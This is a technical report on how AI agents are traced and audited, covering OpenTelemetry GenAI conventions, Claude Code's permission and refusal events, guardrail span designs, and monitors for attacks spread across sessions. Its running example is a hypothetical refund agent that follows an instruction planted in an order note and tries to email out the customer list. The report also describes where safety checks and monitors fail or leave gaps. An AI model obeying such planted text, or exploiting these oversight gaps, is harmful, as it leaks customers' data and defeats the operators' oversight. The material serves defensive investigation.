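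In June, version 1.42.0 of the general conventions moved all the GenAI definitions to a separate repository so that the GenAI group could work at its own pace, according to that month's edition of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). The old definitions remain as deprecated stubs, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to the new repository. The same edition of *OpenTelemetry News* reports that some Kubernetes attributes became stable in that release but doesn't mention a stable GenAI version, which suggests there wasn't one. In August, Wang found no official release in the new repository.

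Shah may have mistaken the move for a stabilisation. Shah's summary also lists `gen_ai.system` in the new standard, but OpenTelemetry had already replaced that attribute with `gen_ai.provider.name`. The conventions very probably still had no stable release at the end of 2026.

Two generations of names are in use. OpenTelemetry tells existing libraries on version 1.36 or older of its conventions to keep that version as the default, and to switch to the newest names only when a developer sets `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. An investigator who searches for `gen_ai.provider.name` will therefore miss every span with the older name, and the search won't produce an error. Groves notes that mismatched names silently produce zeros in dashboards, which are easy to read as "this never happened". Datadog's May edition says the Collector can now normalise GenAI records,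 which should help companies that use both generations. An investigator working with older records should still check which version produced them.

### What frameworks and providers emit

OpenTelemetry's 2025 article on agents said that some frameworks had built-in tracing while others relied on outside tools. By May 2026, Groves found that Pydantic AI, Microsoft's Agent Framework, AWS's Strands and Spring AI all created OpenTelemetry spans directly. Groves also ranked the available software by how closely it followed the conventions. The ranking is one engineer's judgement, but the faults it identifies are specific enough to check.

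Microsoft's framework and Strands ranked near the top. Spring AI used the standard names but stored every value as text, including token counts. Sorted as text, "9" comes after "10000", so a search for unusually large model calls can return the wrong results. The Vercel AI SDK mainly used its own names, and Langfuse and OpenInference converted standard names into their own. Groves found that quality varied most in tracing code that companies had written for themselves.

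Groves advises distrusting claims of compatibility and inspecting the raw spans. OpenTelemetry's tool for this, Weaver, compares emitted records with the conventions. OpenTelemetry used it in its November tests to check the output of agents that write tracing code.

Model providers have also begun to export traces. According to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), a public beta of trace export began in October and covers Claude Managed Agents, the Messages API (which programs use to call Claude models directly) and the company's software libraries for developers. The libraries export traces automatically, but for the other two a developer must first choose a destination in Anthropic's console. Anthropic says the traces record the duration, token counts and identifiers of every agent turn, model call and tool use, under the names in the GenAI conventions.

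This gives the shop a record of the model calls that doesn't depend on its own tracing code. When the shop's server carries out a refund, though, Anthropic can record the model's request for it, but presumably not that the server sent the payment request twice.

Anthropic's add-ins for Microsoft Office show how much detail a provider can include in a trace when it also supplies the agent. Anthropic says that each user turn produces a tree of spans for the prompt, model calls, tool executions and context compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary to save space. Compaction merits its own span because an investigator who assumes that the original text was still in the model's input may misjudge what information the model had. Each uploaded file also gets a span, but outside the tree, so someone investigating an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet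 would have to check those spans too.

By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK, released in March 2025, records model calls, tool calls, guardrail checks and handoffs between agents, and sends these records to OpenAI's dashboard. The SDK uses its own span types, so a company needs a converter to see them alongside other traces. Google's Agent Development Kit builds on OpenTelemetry and creates spans for agent runs, model calls and tool calls. Searching for calls to Google's models can still be awkward because OpenTelemetry's conventions have three provider names for them: `gcp.gemini`, `gcp.vertex_ai` and the catch-all `gcp.gen_ai`.

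### Records of reasoning

The conventions have no separate span for a model's reasoning, and some researchers think agent records should include it. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes three groups of records. Operational records cover the agent's calls to its own functions, cognitive records cover prompts, outputs and reasoning text, and contextual records cover exchanges with outside systems such as databases. *AgentOps* (2024), an earlier and broader taxonomy by Dong, Lu and Zhu, sets out what developers should trace over an agent's whole life cycle.

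In the refund run, a cognitive record might show the model writing that the order note contained an instruction to email the customer list. This would give an investigator a lead and save a great deal of time, but it wouldn't prove why the model acted, because a model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced its action or give a reason that played no part. The absence of such a statement would prove even less, because a model can follow a planted instruction without mentioning it. The investigator would then have to compare the model's input with the tool call it made.

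## Counting and ordering events within a conversation

A trace's parent links show which operation started which, but they don't put two operations with the same parent in order. Timestamps usually do, unless a program writes several events in the same millisecond. Many programs therefore also number their events. Suppose the shop's log contains these four events in a row from the refund run:

```
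 7  14:03:08.402  api_request    model replies with a refund call
 8  14:03:08.402  tool_decision  refund allowed
 9  14:03:12.655  tool_result    refund succeeded
11  14:03:15.118  tool_decision  email rejected
```

The first two have the same timestamp, but their numbers show that the model's reply came before the permission. The numbering also skips 10, so an event is missing. Judging by its position, it was probably the record of the third model call, which produced the email request.

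A gap in the numbering is worth investigating, but it does not prove that something went wrong, because a filter may have been set to drop the event or store it elsewhere. Consecutive numbers do not prove that the log is complete either. A crash that destroys the last five events of a run leaves no gap, and someone who deliberately deletes a record may renumber the rest.

### What Claude Code's sequence number counts

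Claude Code numbers its events in a field called `event.sequence`. Anthropic explains that the counter belongs to a process, meaning one running copy of the program, rather than to a conversation. It starts at 0 with each new process and continues until that process ends. If the user clears the conversation, the counter continues under a new `session.id`. If the user resumes a conversation in a new process, the counter restarts at 0 under the conversation's existing `session.id`.

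Suppose one process writes events 0 to 57 in a first conversation, the user clears it, and the same process writes events 58 to 90 in a second. The next day the user resumes the second conversation, and a new process adds events 0 to 20. Someone who searches for the second conversation's `session.id` finds events 58 to 90 followed by events 0 to 20. The conversation has 54 events, although the highest number is 90 and the latest is 20. No events are missing before 58, because the first process wrote its events 0 to 57 in the other conversation.

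Anthropic advises sorting events by timestamp and using the sequence number only to break ties. Anyone looking for gaps in the sequence should look within a single process, and a drop in the numbers strongly suggests that a new process has taken over. Timestamps are less reliable if the user resumes the conversation on a different computer, because the two computers' clocks may disagree. By default, the events don't include an identifier for the machine.

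### Retries, second decisions and turns

An investigator can tell a second decision from a retry by counting distinct tool call identifiers. The refund has only one, so the second payment was a retry. Counting model responses would be less reliable because one response can contain several tool calls. Two refund calls could share a `request_id`, but each would have its own `tool_use_id`.

An attempt number directly distinguishes a retry from a second decision. If the refund program numbered its payment attempts, it would label a retry "attempt 2", while two separate decisions would each produce an "attempt 1". The shop could also use these counts to look for other customers with the same problem, by listing every refund call that led to more than one successful payment.

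The shop's engineers would have to add that attempt number themselves. Claude Code's own attempt numbers cover its requests to the model. Retrying one of those may produce a different tool call, whereas a retried payment request is for the same 40 dollars.

Claude Code writes a single `api_error` event when it gives up on a request, rather than one for each failed try. The event's `attempt` value gives the number of tries, which by default can reach 11 (the original request and ten retries). The count restarts at 1 whenever Claude Code reissues a request because a streamed reply broke off partway, so an `attempt` value of 3 can follow more than three tries. If a later try succeeds, the ordinary events don't show the earlier failures, but the trace does because the model call's span records each retry.

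To find where in a conversation an action happened, an investigator can number the turns by listing the distinct `prompt.id` values in time order, although the agent may have started some of those turns on its own. The refund and the attempted email both happened in the first turn, so no earlier customer message could have led to either. If the email had come in turn 30, the investigator would have had 29 earlier turns to read. Claude Code also records an event when it compacts a conversation, with approximate token counts before and after. An investigator can use the event's timestamp to check whether the model still had the full order note when it tried to send the email, or perhaps only a summary.

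### Messages, conversations and false alarms

A check that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless messages sounds accurate. Over a long conversation, though, it has many chances to be wrong. If p is the false alarm rate per message and n is the number of messages checked, the chance of at least one false alarm is

```
1 - (1 - p)^n  =  1 - 0.999^200  ≈  0.18
```

About 18 percent of harmless conversations with 200 checked messages would contain a false alarm. Reducing that to 1 percent would require a check that wrongly flags only about 1 message in 20,000.

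The formula assumes that errors are independent, but within a conversation they often aren't. A customer who asks about drain cleaner may repeatedly trigger a check for dangerous chemicals, while most customers never trigger it. If false alarms cluster like this, they affect fewer conversations. In the extreme case, where the check flags either every message in a conversation or none, only 0.1 percent of conversations have a false alarm. The upper limit is 20 percent (200 × 0.1 percent), reached only if no conversation has more than one. A company therefore can't calculate its rate per conversation from its rate per message alone and has to measure it.

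The same arithmetic applies to sessions. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, had a language model judge synthetic sessions one at a time. Each test scenario consisted of many sessions and counted as flagged if the model flagged any of them. The model wrongly flagged 3 of 14 ordinary harmless scenarios. With roughly 17 sessions per scenario, an error rate of 1 to 2 percent per session would be enough to explain this result.

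### One refusal, two events

Claude Code writes an `api_refusal` event when a model declines a request. Anthropic's servers can then retry the request on a different model. If that model also refuses, the turn produces two refusal events, though the user sees only one refusal. The `server_fallback_hop` field is true if the servers retried the request on another model after the refusal, and false if the refusal ended the request.

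Suppose the first model refuses in 100 turns, and the fallback model answers 60 of them and refuses the other 40. The log then contains 140 refusal events, but users saw 40 refusals, and 100 turns involved at least one. All three counts are useful, but a chart labelled "refusals" could show any of them. A breakdown by topic can also mislead, because the events for retried refusals don't record whether the refusal had a category. Dividing the number of categorised refusals by 140 would understate how common they are.

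Session counts can also overstate the number of conversations. Claude Code's session metric goes up at the start of each session and labels it as fresh, resumed or continued, so starting a conversation once and resuming it twice presumably adds three to the count. It also counts launches of a dashboard program that holds no conversation, unless someone filters them out.

### Why metrics omit most identifiers

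A metrics system stores a separate series of numbers for each combination of labels. Claude Code's token counter distinguishes four types of token, so a company that uses one model gets four series. If the company adds a conversation identifier as a label and has 10,000 conversations a day, it gets 40,000 new series every day, nearly all of which stop growing within hours. Engineers call the number of combinations the metric's cardinality, and storage costs rise with it.

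Anthropic keeps `prompt.id`, `agent_id` and `workflow.run_id` off Claude Code's metrics because they would cause "unbounded cardinality". It attaches `session.id` by default, but operators can remove it to save money. The metrics can therefore show how many tokens a conversation used, but not which message or sub-agent used them.

Finer counts have to come from events, which a database can group after the fact. This query counts the tool calls in each conversation:

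```
SELECT session_id, COUNT(DISTINCT tool_use_id)
FROM events
WHERE event_name = 'tool_decision'
GROUP BY session_id
```

Counting distinct identifiers gives three for the refund run. Counting `tool_result` events would give two and miss the attempted email, because Claude Code doesn't write a result for a call it rejected. Counting distinct identifiers also avoids double counting if the log contains the same event twice.

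Some events include precomputed totals, but totals in the same event can differ in scope. When a sub-agent finishes, Claude Code records an event with the number of tool calls the sub-agent made over its whole run, but the token total in that event covers only the sub-agent's last model request.

### What counts reveal across messages and sessions

*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), presented by two Salesforce data scientists at the [un]prompted security conference in March 2026, describes a system that works almost entirely from such counts. Salesforce's Agentforce platform lets business customers build their own agents. Rittinghouse and Huang report that the system reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading what customers wrote. At that volume, a check with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per prompt would produce 1,800 false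 alerts a day.

According to published notes on *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, the system measures how often an agent queries the database in a session, how much of the available data it reads, and whether it touches sensitive or rarely used fields. It then compares each session with what is normal for that user, agent and organisation. A refund agent that usually reads one order would stand out if it read 5,000 customer records, even if every message in the conversation looked harmless. The team also tried scoring the complexity of database queries, but simple counts worked better. It dropped the score because agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly reflected the agent's design.

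These counts depended on identifiers. Salesforce's early logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it, so the team couldn't tell a busy employee from a compromised agent. The system also had a delay of 12 to 24 hours, which was too long to stop an email. According to the notes, it may also raise extra false alarms during a new agent's first 14 days.

The ratio of prompts to alerts doesn't show how well the system detects misuse, since a system that never raised an alert would have a better ratio. The notes don't include figures for how many alerts were correct or how much misuse the system missed, and the team was still working on scoring past alerts. Some of Salesforce's related work used more than metadata. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) describes a proof of concept that had more than 30 behavioural measures and also used signals from content filters,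 such as toxicity scores.

A comparison with past behaviour may still miss someone who spreads a harmful project over many small, ordinary-looking sessions. *Magnet* (2026) argues that monitors should track what a user has obtained from the system over time, because the goal may not be apparent from any single session. Claude Code emits the raw events, and Anthropic says that the operator's own monitoring system is responsible for correlating them across sessions.

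In Azarafrooz's tests, a model did poorly when given the whole history to read. The tests tried three ways of using the same model to find 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions. In a harder version, many of the individual sessions looked innocent.

| What the model read | Attacks caught, of 26 | Attacks caught in the harder version, of 26 | False alarms, of 28 harmless scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
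| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| A memory of up to 50 selected entries | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The full log always fitted well within the model's input limit, so the attacks the model missed were in its input. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages get lost among many ordinary ones, and concludes that a small, selective memory works better.

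The selective memory did better in these tests, but the totals overstate its advantage in cross-session detection. In the harder version, the model missed 12 attacks when it judged sessions separately. It caught 5 of them with the full log and 6 with the selective memory. Most of the memory's lead came from attacks that were visible in a single session but that the model overlooked in the full log. It is also unclear how much the size limit helped. No attack scenario had more than 40 messages, so if each entry holds one message, a 50-entry memory had room for everything. The ranking of the entries, or the different instructions that came with them, may have mattered more. Azarafrooz used synthetic data and models from one company, and asks readers to treat the numbers as directional.

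Selection can also fail when the memory ranks messages by how surprising they are. It lost one attack that was visible in the full log, because the relevant messages no longer looked surprising enough. *Magnet* reports a similar weakness in methods that compress a history along a single dimension, since noisy content can push out the relevant signal.

All of these methods count events by a shared identifier, such as a user or an agent, which is lost when someone splits the work among several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups requests by content instead. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score, and the system then groups it with similar requests from any account. When the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set threshold, a second model reads the related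 conversations together. Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none would have triggered alone.

In simulated traffic, this caught distributed attacks about 30 percent earlier than the ordinary monitor did, with negligible delay for about 99 percent of traffic. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. The simulated streams contained at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a large provider's traffic would presumably contain far more. Brown and colleagues count false alarms per harmless conversation, which avoids the problem with rates per message.

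## Recording which safety layer acted

A guardrail blocked the email in the refund run, but several other safety layers could have stopped it with the same visible result. The shop needs to know which one acted. If a check recognised the customer list, the shop has a defence that works. But if the agent gave up only because a checking service didn't answer, nobody knows what the service would have decided, and the same attempt might succeed next time.

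### Eight layers that could have stopped the email

The layers act in roughly this order:

| Layer | How it could have stopped the email | What it would leave in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Declines the planted instruction or ignores it | A refusal, ordinary text or nothing, and no email tool call |
| Provider's classifier | Cuts off the model's response | A response that ends with the stop reason `refusal` |
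| Guardrail on input or output | Removes the order note before the model reads it, or blocks the email's text | A guardrail span, if the product creates one |
| Permission rule | Forbids the agent to use the email tool | A rejected tool call |
| Action classifier | Judges the tool call unsafe | A rejected tool call, perhaps with a verdict |
| Hook | Runs the shop's own code, which rejects the call | A rejected tool call, with a hook as its source |
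| Human approval | An employee answers "no" | A rejected tool call, with a person as its source |
| Sandbox or network gateway | Refuses the connection to the mail server | An accepted tool call that fails, and an entry in the gateway's log |

The order in which safety layers act varies between products. An input guardrail acts before the model, since it checks text the model has not yet read. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, rules that forbid a call or require a prompt come before the action classifier. Claude Code's hooks can act at more than one point, because one type runs before a tool call and another responds to a permission request.

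The steps recorded in the trace help locate where the email failed. If there is no tool call for the email, something stopped the attempt at the model or earlier. If there is a tool call but it never ran, that suggests one of the permission layers blocked it. If the tool ran and no email arrived, the cause could be the sandbox, the gateway or an ordinary mail failure.

One layer's approval can also prevent a later layer from running. Developers using the Agent SDK can add their own approval step through a callback named `canUseTool`, but Anthropic warns that a tool call approved earlier, for instance by an allow rule, skips it. If the shop had an allow rule for its email tool, an employee assigned to approve outgoing mail would never see the request. The log would contain no human decision, which would not be evidence that the employee consented.

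Neither the customer nor the agent can reliably identify which safety layer acted. A customer who only wanted a 40-dollar refund might not notice that any layer had acted. After a rejected tool call, a model might write "I'm unable to send that email" whether the cause was a rule, a classifier or a timeout, and it may have no information about which.

### Refusals by the model and by the provider

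If the model had declined in an ordinary sentence, such as "I can't send customer data to that address", the response would have ended normally, and only someone who read the text would have found the refusal. If the model had ignored the planted instruction and confirmed the refund, there would have been no refusal.

The stop reason `refusal` is easier to search for but harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, responses from Claude 4 and later models end this way when streaming classifiers intervene. These are separate checks that can stop a response while the model is still producing it. Anthropic's Agent SDK instructions describe the same value as the simplest way to detect that the model has declined. The stop reason alone therefore doesn't show whether the model or the provider's classifier acted. The shop might change the model's behaviour by rewriting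 its instructions, but it can't adjust the provider's classifier.

The response can also include a category and an explanation. In Claude Code's `api_refusal` event, the fields `has_category` and `has_explanation` record whether each was present. The event omits the category itself unless an operator sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`. According to Anthropic, `has_category` is true only for four categories: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`. A category probably points to a policy check rather than the model's own judgement, but a false `has_category` shows very little, because the response may have included a category outside the four. None of the four obviously covers a leaked customer list, so `has_category` might well have been false even if a classifier had stopped the email.

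A refusal arrives in a successful response, so Claude Code doesn't write an `api_error` event. An engineer who searches for errors will therefore miss the refusal. A fallback model can add a second event, which an engineer counting refusals has to allow for.

A 2025 version of Anthropic's guidance shows a response that contains only "Hello.." before the refusal, with no message to explain the interruption. The shop's application has to supply that message for the customer. If the developers wrote the same apology for refusals, timeouts and blocked tools, a customer's screenshot won't show which one occurred.

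According to the same guidance, developers should remove or change the refused turn before resuming the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue. As a result, the chat history in the shop's database may no longer contain the message that led to the refusal, and an investigator should look for it in the record of the model call.

### The proposed guardrail span

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions have spans for model calls and tool calls but not for safety checks. A proposed addition named `apply_guardrail` would give each check its own span, placed under the operation it protects:

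```
execute_tool send_email
 └─ apply_guardrail outbound-mail
      decision: deny
      policy:   customer-data
```

An investigator can tell from the parent span what the guardrail was protecting. If the parent is a `chat` span, the guardrail checked text going to or from the model, and if it is an `execute_tool` span, as here, the guardrail checked an action.

The proposal defines five decisions. `allow` lets the content or action through, and `deny` blocks it. `modify` changes it, for instance by removing names. `warn` lets it through with a warning, and `audit` lets it through and only keeps a record. For the email, the guardrail might have detected the same thing whether the decision was `deny` or `audit`, but the customer list would have left the company only if it was `audit`.

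The proposal also separates the guardian, the service that does the checking, from the policy it applies. The shop could use one service with a strict policy for outgoing email and a looser one for replies to customers. If the email had got through, an engineer would want to know whether the service had failed to recognise customer data or had recognised it under a policy that allowed sending it. The engineer would need a better detector in the first case but would only have to edit the policy in the second.

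The `apply_guardrail` span is probably still a proposed addition to the conventions, although Google already uses the name in a product. In late November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* registry listed nine operations, none of them `apply_guardrail`, and no attributes for a guardrail's decision or policy. Their absence isn't conclusive, because the registry only lists definitions that have moved to the new repository, where work has continued. Wang, who reviewed the new repository in August, lists a `plan` operation that the registry lacks, but no guardrail operation.

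In a separate request to OpenTelemetry, the contributor slovingu8688-beep points out that the conventions cover actions that took place but have no standard event for actions that a system evaluated and deliberately did not carry out. The blocked email is one such action. The contributor suggests attaching a small event to an existing span rather than creating a new type of span.

### A rival design and its reviewers

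In May 2026 a contributor with the username eeee2345 proposed another design, *Agent threat detection semantic conventions*, in an OpenTelemetry enhancement proposal (OTEP). Its attributes hold the identifier of the rule that matched, the name and version of the ruleset, the severity, the action taken and an optional correlation identifier. A guardrail could write them directly on the `execute_tool` span. If several rules matched, each would get its own event or child span.

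The rival design has four actions: `allow`, `block`, `warn` and `ask`. `ask` covers human approval, which none of the five `apply_guardrail` decisions does, but the design has no equivalent of `modify`. The proposal discusses values such as `redacted` but leaves them out because vendors might each use them differently. If a guardrail had removed the customers' names and let the email through, none of the four actions would describe that accurately.

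Companies often test a new guardrail in "shadow mode", where it evaluates real traffic but can't stop anything. Recording `block` in this mode misleads operators, so the proposal *Agent threat detection semantic conventions* recommends recording `allow` and using the rule and severity to show what the guardrail found.

Reviewers disagreed about the attribute names. In an earlier discussion, some had objected to the prefix `gen_ai.` because a firewall that inspects MCP tool calls can act where no generative model is involved, so the proposal used `agent.` instead. The same objection applies to Google's implementation of `apply_guardrail`, whose attributes begin with `gen_ai.security`. Another reviewer, luckyPipewrench, asked eeee2345 to remove the named products from the document so that no ruleset would appear favored before the project had accepted the attributes. An automated review by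 GitHub's Copilot found that the text discouraged using the correlation identifier for joins in one place but called it the natural join key in another.

None of this was resolved there. Project member trask explained that OpenTelemetry doesn't generally use enhancement proposals for naming conventions, and eeee2345 closed the proposal the day it opened and took it back to the GenAI repository. The closing comment listed the attributes under `gen_ai.` again, so even the prefix seems to have been unsettled.

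### What Google and Microsoft emit

Model Armor is Google's service for screening the text that passes between agents, models and tools. According to Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans*, a company can attach it to a gateway or to one of Google's MCP servers. It produces a parent span named `apply_guardrail "Google Cloud Model Armor"`, with a child span named Request Path for input and another named Response Path for output.

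The parent span records where the check ran and which service ran it. The child spans record the decision, so a search for parent spans with the decision `deny` would return nothing, even if there had been hundreds of blocks. "Input" may also include outgoing email. If Model Armor protected the server that sends the shop's mail, the email would presumably count as input because it would reach that server as a request.

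Each child can record separately whether the content matched a filter, which filters it matched and what Model Armor did in response. This is useful because a match doesn't always lead to a block. If Model Armor had redacted the customers' details and let the rest of the email through, the decision would be `modify`, and someone who counted only denials would miss the redaction.

The policy attribute holds the full name of the template, which is Google's term for a set of filter settings. None of the attributes Google Cloud lists records the template's version. If someone at the shop tightened the template after the incident, an investigator who looked it up from the span would find the new settings, which might not explain the guardrail's decision.

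When Model Armor receives content of a type it doesn't support, it creates a span with an error. The span shows that the check didn't take place, but an investigator would have to use the gateway's settings or logs to find out whether the content went through anyway.

Microsoft's library leaves more of the record to the developer. Microsoft recommends placing each guardrail span under the model call or tool call it protects, and allows several under one operation when a company chains its checks. If the first guardrail denies an email and the program then stops, the second never runs, so its missing span doesn't mean it would have allowed the email.

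A single check can find several problems, so the library records each one as a separate event on the span. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires each finding to have a risk category and a severity. A finding can also include a score, the policy's identifier, name and version, and a decision for that policy alone. An email containing a customer list and an insult could produce two findings with different decisions, while the span holds the overall result.

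The library lets a program change the decision during the check. In Microsoft's example, the program opens the span with `ALLOW` and changes it to `DENY` when the check finds hate speech. If a program written this way crashed during the check, the span could keep its initial `ALLOW` although the guardrail had approved nothing. Developers can avoid this by leaving the decision empty until the check finishes. An investigator who finds an `ALLOW` on a span that also has an error should treat it as no verdict.

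Products also differ over whether a block counts as an error. Mend, a security company, marks a guardrail span as an error only if the guardrail itself fails, because it considers a block a successful check. Under that rule, the blocked email wouldn't appear as a failure on a dashboard. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, sets `rail.stop` to true on the span of the check that blocked a request. It also creates spans for the outside services that its checks use, such as a jailbreak detector, so an engineer can see whether a check had trouble reaching one.

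The text that a guardrail examined is usually missing from the record. None of Model Armor's listed attributes contains it, and Mend and Microsoft record it only if a developer enables this.

### How Claude Code records a permission decision

For each decision on a tool call, Claude Code writes a `tool_decision` event with the result, `accept` or `reject`, and a `source`. Suppose the shop runs its guardrail from a hook. The blocked email then produces an event like this:

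```
event        tool_decision
tool_name    mcp_tool
decision     reject
source       hook
```

Nothing in this event identifies the call as an email. If the email tool runs on an MCP server that the shop configured itself, `tool_name` is always `mcp_tool`, and the tool's real name appears in another field only with `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`. Even then, Anthropic lists only the server and tool names for MCP calls in this event. The `tool_result` event can include a call's arguments, but a rejected call doesn't produce one. An investigator would need the model's output or the guardrail's own record to find out which address the agent tried to write to.

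The source `hook` also doesn't identify which hook acted. Individual hooks have their own spans only in a detailed tracing mode that Anthropic advises against using in production. The shop's hook should therefore write its own record, including the `tool_use_id` it receives from Claude Code.

An `accept` can approve something other than what the model requested, because a permission decision can rewrite the tool's input before accepting the call. The equivalent `apply_guardrail` decision would be `modify`. With tool details turned on, an investigator can detect a rewritten shell command by comparing the command in the `tool_decision` event with the one in the `tool_result` event.

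The vaguest source is `config`, meaning that Claude Code decided without a prompt. It covers project settings, a user's allow and deny rules, company policy, command-line options, the permission mode and the action classifier. An `accept` can also be recorded as `config` because of an earlier approval in an interactive session or because Claude Code treats the tool as inherently safe. Anthropic says that `config` is also recorded when a permission prompt fails, for example because the approval program returns an invalid answer. No attribute identifies the rule or setting that blocked a call.

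The explanation may be more mundane for an unattended agent such as the shop's. Anthropic says that, from version 2.1.302, Agent SDK runs start in a manual mode if no permission mode is set. Claude Code then denies calls that need approval unless something such as an allow rule or a hook approves them. If the shop's developers had forgotten this when they upgraded, the agent might have been unable to send any email, including harmless receipts. The rejections would be recorded as `config`, as they would if a security engineer had deliberately forbidden the email tool.

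Sources that name a user can also be misleading. In an interactive session, `user_reject` means someone chose "No". In an Agent SDK session, it can also mean that a call matched a deny rule in the personal settings, with no person involved. `user_abort` means someone dismissed the prompt without answering or interrupted the turn, and they may have done so only to correct a typing error, not because they objected to the tool call.

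### When the classifier gives no answer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier that checks each action. Anthropic pairs it with a probe that scans tool outputs for planted instructions before they enter the agent's context. In the refund run, the probe could have caught the order note, and the classifier could have caught the email. A rejection by the classifier doesn't show whether the probe flagged anything.

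Since version 2.1.301, the `tool_decision` event has included the classifier's outcome in `classifier_verdict`. `allow` and `block` are judgements about the call. `no_verdict` means the check ran but gave no usable answer. `unavailable` means the request to the classifier failed, for instance because it timed out, or a server-side review returned no verdict. Claude Code denies the call in both cases, and Anthropic stresses that a denial with `no_verdict` doesn't mean the classifier found the call unsafe.

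This would separate judgements from faults neatly if every fault ended up under the right label. But a check that fails partway through can also end as `block`. Suppose the classifier normally examines 1,000 tool calls a day and blocks 10 of them. One day 50 checks fail partway and end as `block`, and the classifier blocks about 1 percent of the remaining 950:

```
50 + 0.01 × 950  ≈  60 blocks
```

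The log shows six times as many blocks as usual. A security team could easily mistake this for an attack, even though the agents behaved exactly as they did the day before.

The attribute `classifier_category` can help here if tool details are turned on. It records the built-in rule behind a block, such as `data_exfiltration`, which would be the obvious one for the customer list. A check that failed partway presumably doesn't record a rule, so a sudden increase in blocks without categories suggests a fault. The category is also missing if the classifier named several rules or one that the operator wrote, so this test isn't decisive. An increase in `unavailable` at the same time would make a fault more likely.

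A rejection can also result from earlier ones. After repeated blocks, Claude Code shows a prompt. If nobody is there to answer it, as may happen in an unattended run, Claude Code denies the call and records `config` without a verdict. That event alone looks like a rule match, so an investigator has to check earlier events in the session to see that the classifier had already blocked several calls.

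### The safety event that Anthropic withdrew

For a short time in 2026, Claude Code produced a record, `safety_event`, that investigators could use to answer many of these questions. It had a reason code, such as `rule:policySettings`, `hook:PreToolUse` or `classifier:auto-mode`, which distinguished causes that `tool_decision` combines under `config`. The record could also show whether a rule came from company policy, a project or a user's own settings. Besides `accept` and `reject`, it had a third decision, `sent_back`, for when a hook blocked a tool's result or the end of a turn.

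When the sandbox's network proxy refused connections from a command, the event also recorded the number of distinct ones, up to 20. The count matters because the sandbox acts after permission has been granted. If a script tried to send the customer list and the proxy refused the connection, `tool_decision` would still read `accept`.

Anthropic describes the event for versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311. Versions from 2.1.312 don't send it, and no setting turns it back on. In the earlier versions, a session stops sending it the next time it refreshes its feature flags, settings that a company can change remotely. Sessions that don't fetch those flags, such as some on Amazon Bedrock, can keep sending it. One session's log might therefore contain safety events for the first hour and none for the second, even if safety checks acted in both.

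Anthropic now directs operators to `tool_decision`, which shows that Claude Code refused a call but not always which check blocked it. Operators can preserve some of this missing information for investigators by logging decisions in their own hooks and keeping their network gateway logs.

### From record to conclusion

For Claude Code 2.1.301 or later, the surviving records support these conclusions. An investigator should read the verdict before the source, because a classifier's decision also has the source `config`.

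| Record | Conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| `api_refusal` | The model or the provider's classifier refused | Which of the two |
| `reject`, verdict `block`, category present | Judged unsafe | Whether the judgement was correct |
| `reject`, verdict `block`, no category | Probably judged unsafe | Whether the check failed partway |
| `reject`, verdict `no_verdict` | No verdict | What a usable answer would have been |
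| `reject`, verdict `unavailable` | Check unavailable | What the classifier would have decided |
| `reject`, source `config`, no verdict | Rule matched, or nobody could approve the call | Which rule or setting, or whether a prompt failed |
| `reject`, source `hook` | The operator's own code refused | Which hook, and why |
| `reject`, source `user_reject`, interactive session | Person declined | The person's reason |
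| `reject`, source `user_reject`, Agent SDK session | Person declined or personal deny rule matched | Which of the two |
| `reject`, source `user_abort` | Nobody answered the prompt | Whether anyone objected to the call |
| `accept`, then a failed tool call | Permission layers allowed the call | Whether a sandbox, a gateway or an ordinary fault stopped it |

Older versions lack `classifier_verdict`, so a block by the classifier looks the same as a rule match. A company that compares this year's rule matches with last year's may see a drop caused entirely by the new attribute.

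The blocked email in the refund run belongs in the `hook` row. Claude Code's event shows that the shop's own code refused the call, but the reason for the refusal has to come from the guardrail that the code queried.

### The minimum record

A guardrail could settle the question with seven facts:

```
layer      outbound-mail guardrail, called from a hook
version    guardrail 3.2, policy revision 14
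policy     customer-data
decision   deny
reason     customer list addressed to an outside domain
target     send_email, arguments, with its tool_use_id
enforced   yes
```

The version has to cover the policy as well as the software, since someone may change either after the incident. The reason should distinguish a judgement from a fault, so a guardrail that denies an email because its detector timed out should record the timeout. The target should identify the tool call and the part of it that the guardrail checked, because a guardrail that checked an email's text but not its attachment could correctly record `allow` for a message with the whole customer list attached.

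Existing products each record part of this information. Model Armor records the service, template, decision and reason, but not the template version. Microsoft's findings include an optional field for the policy version. Claude Code's `tool_decision` identifies the tool call and outcome precisely but records little about the policy.

The hardest fact for a guardrail to record is whether its decision was enforced. It can log that it returned `deny`, but the response may have arrived after the agent's program stopped waiting, or the guardrail may have been in shadow mode without its developers having marked it as such. The program that would have carried out the action is a more reliable source. For the email, the best evidence is Claude Code's `reject` for the same `tool_use_id`, together with a mail server log that shows no message to the outside address.

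## Joining records kept by separate systems

Claude Code's log and the mail server's log share no trace identifier. To compare them, an investigator has to join them by pairing entries that contain the same value, called the join key.

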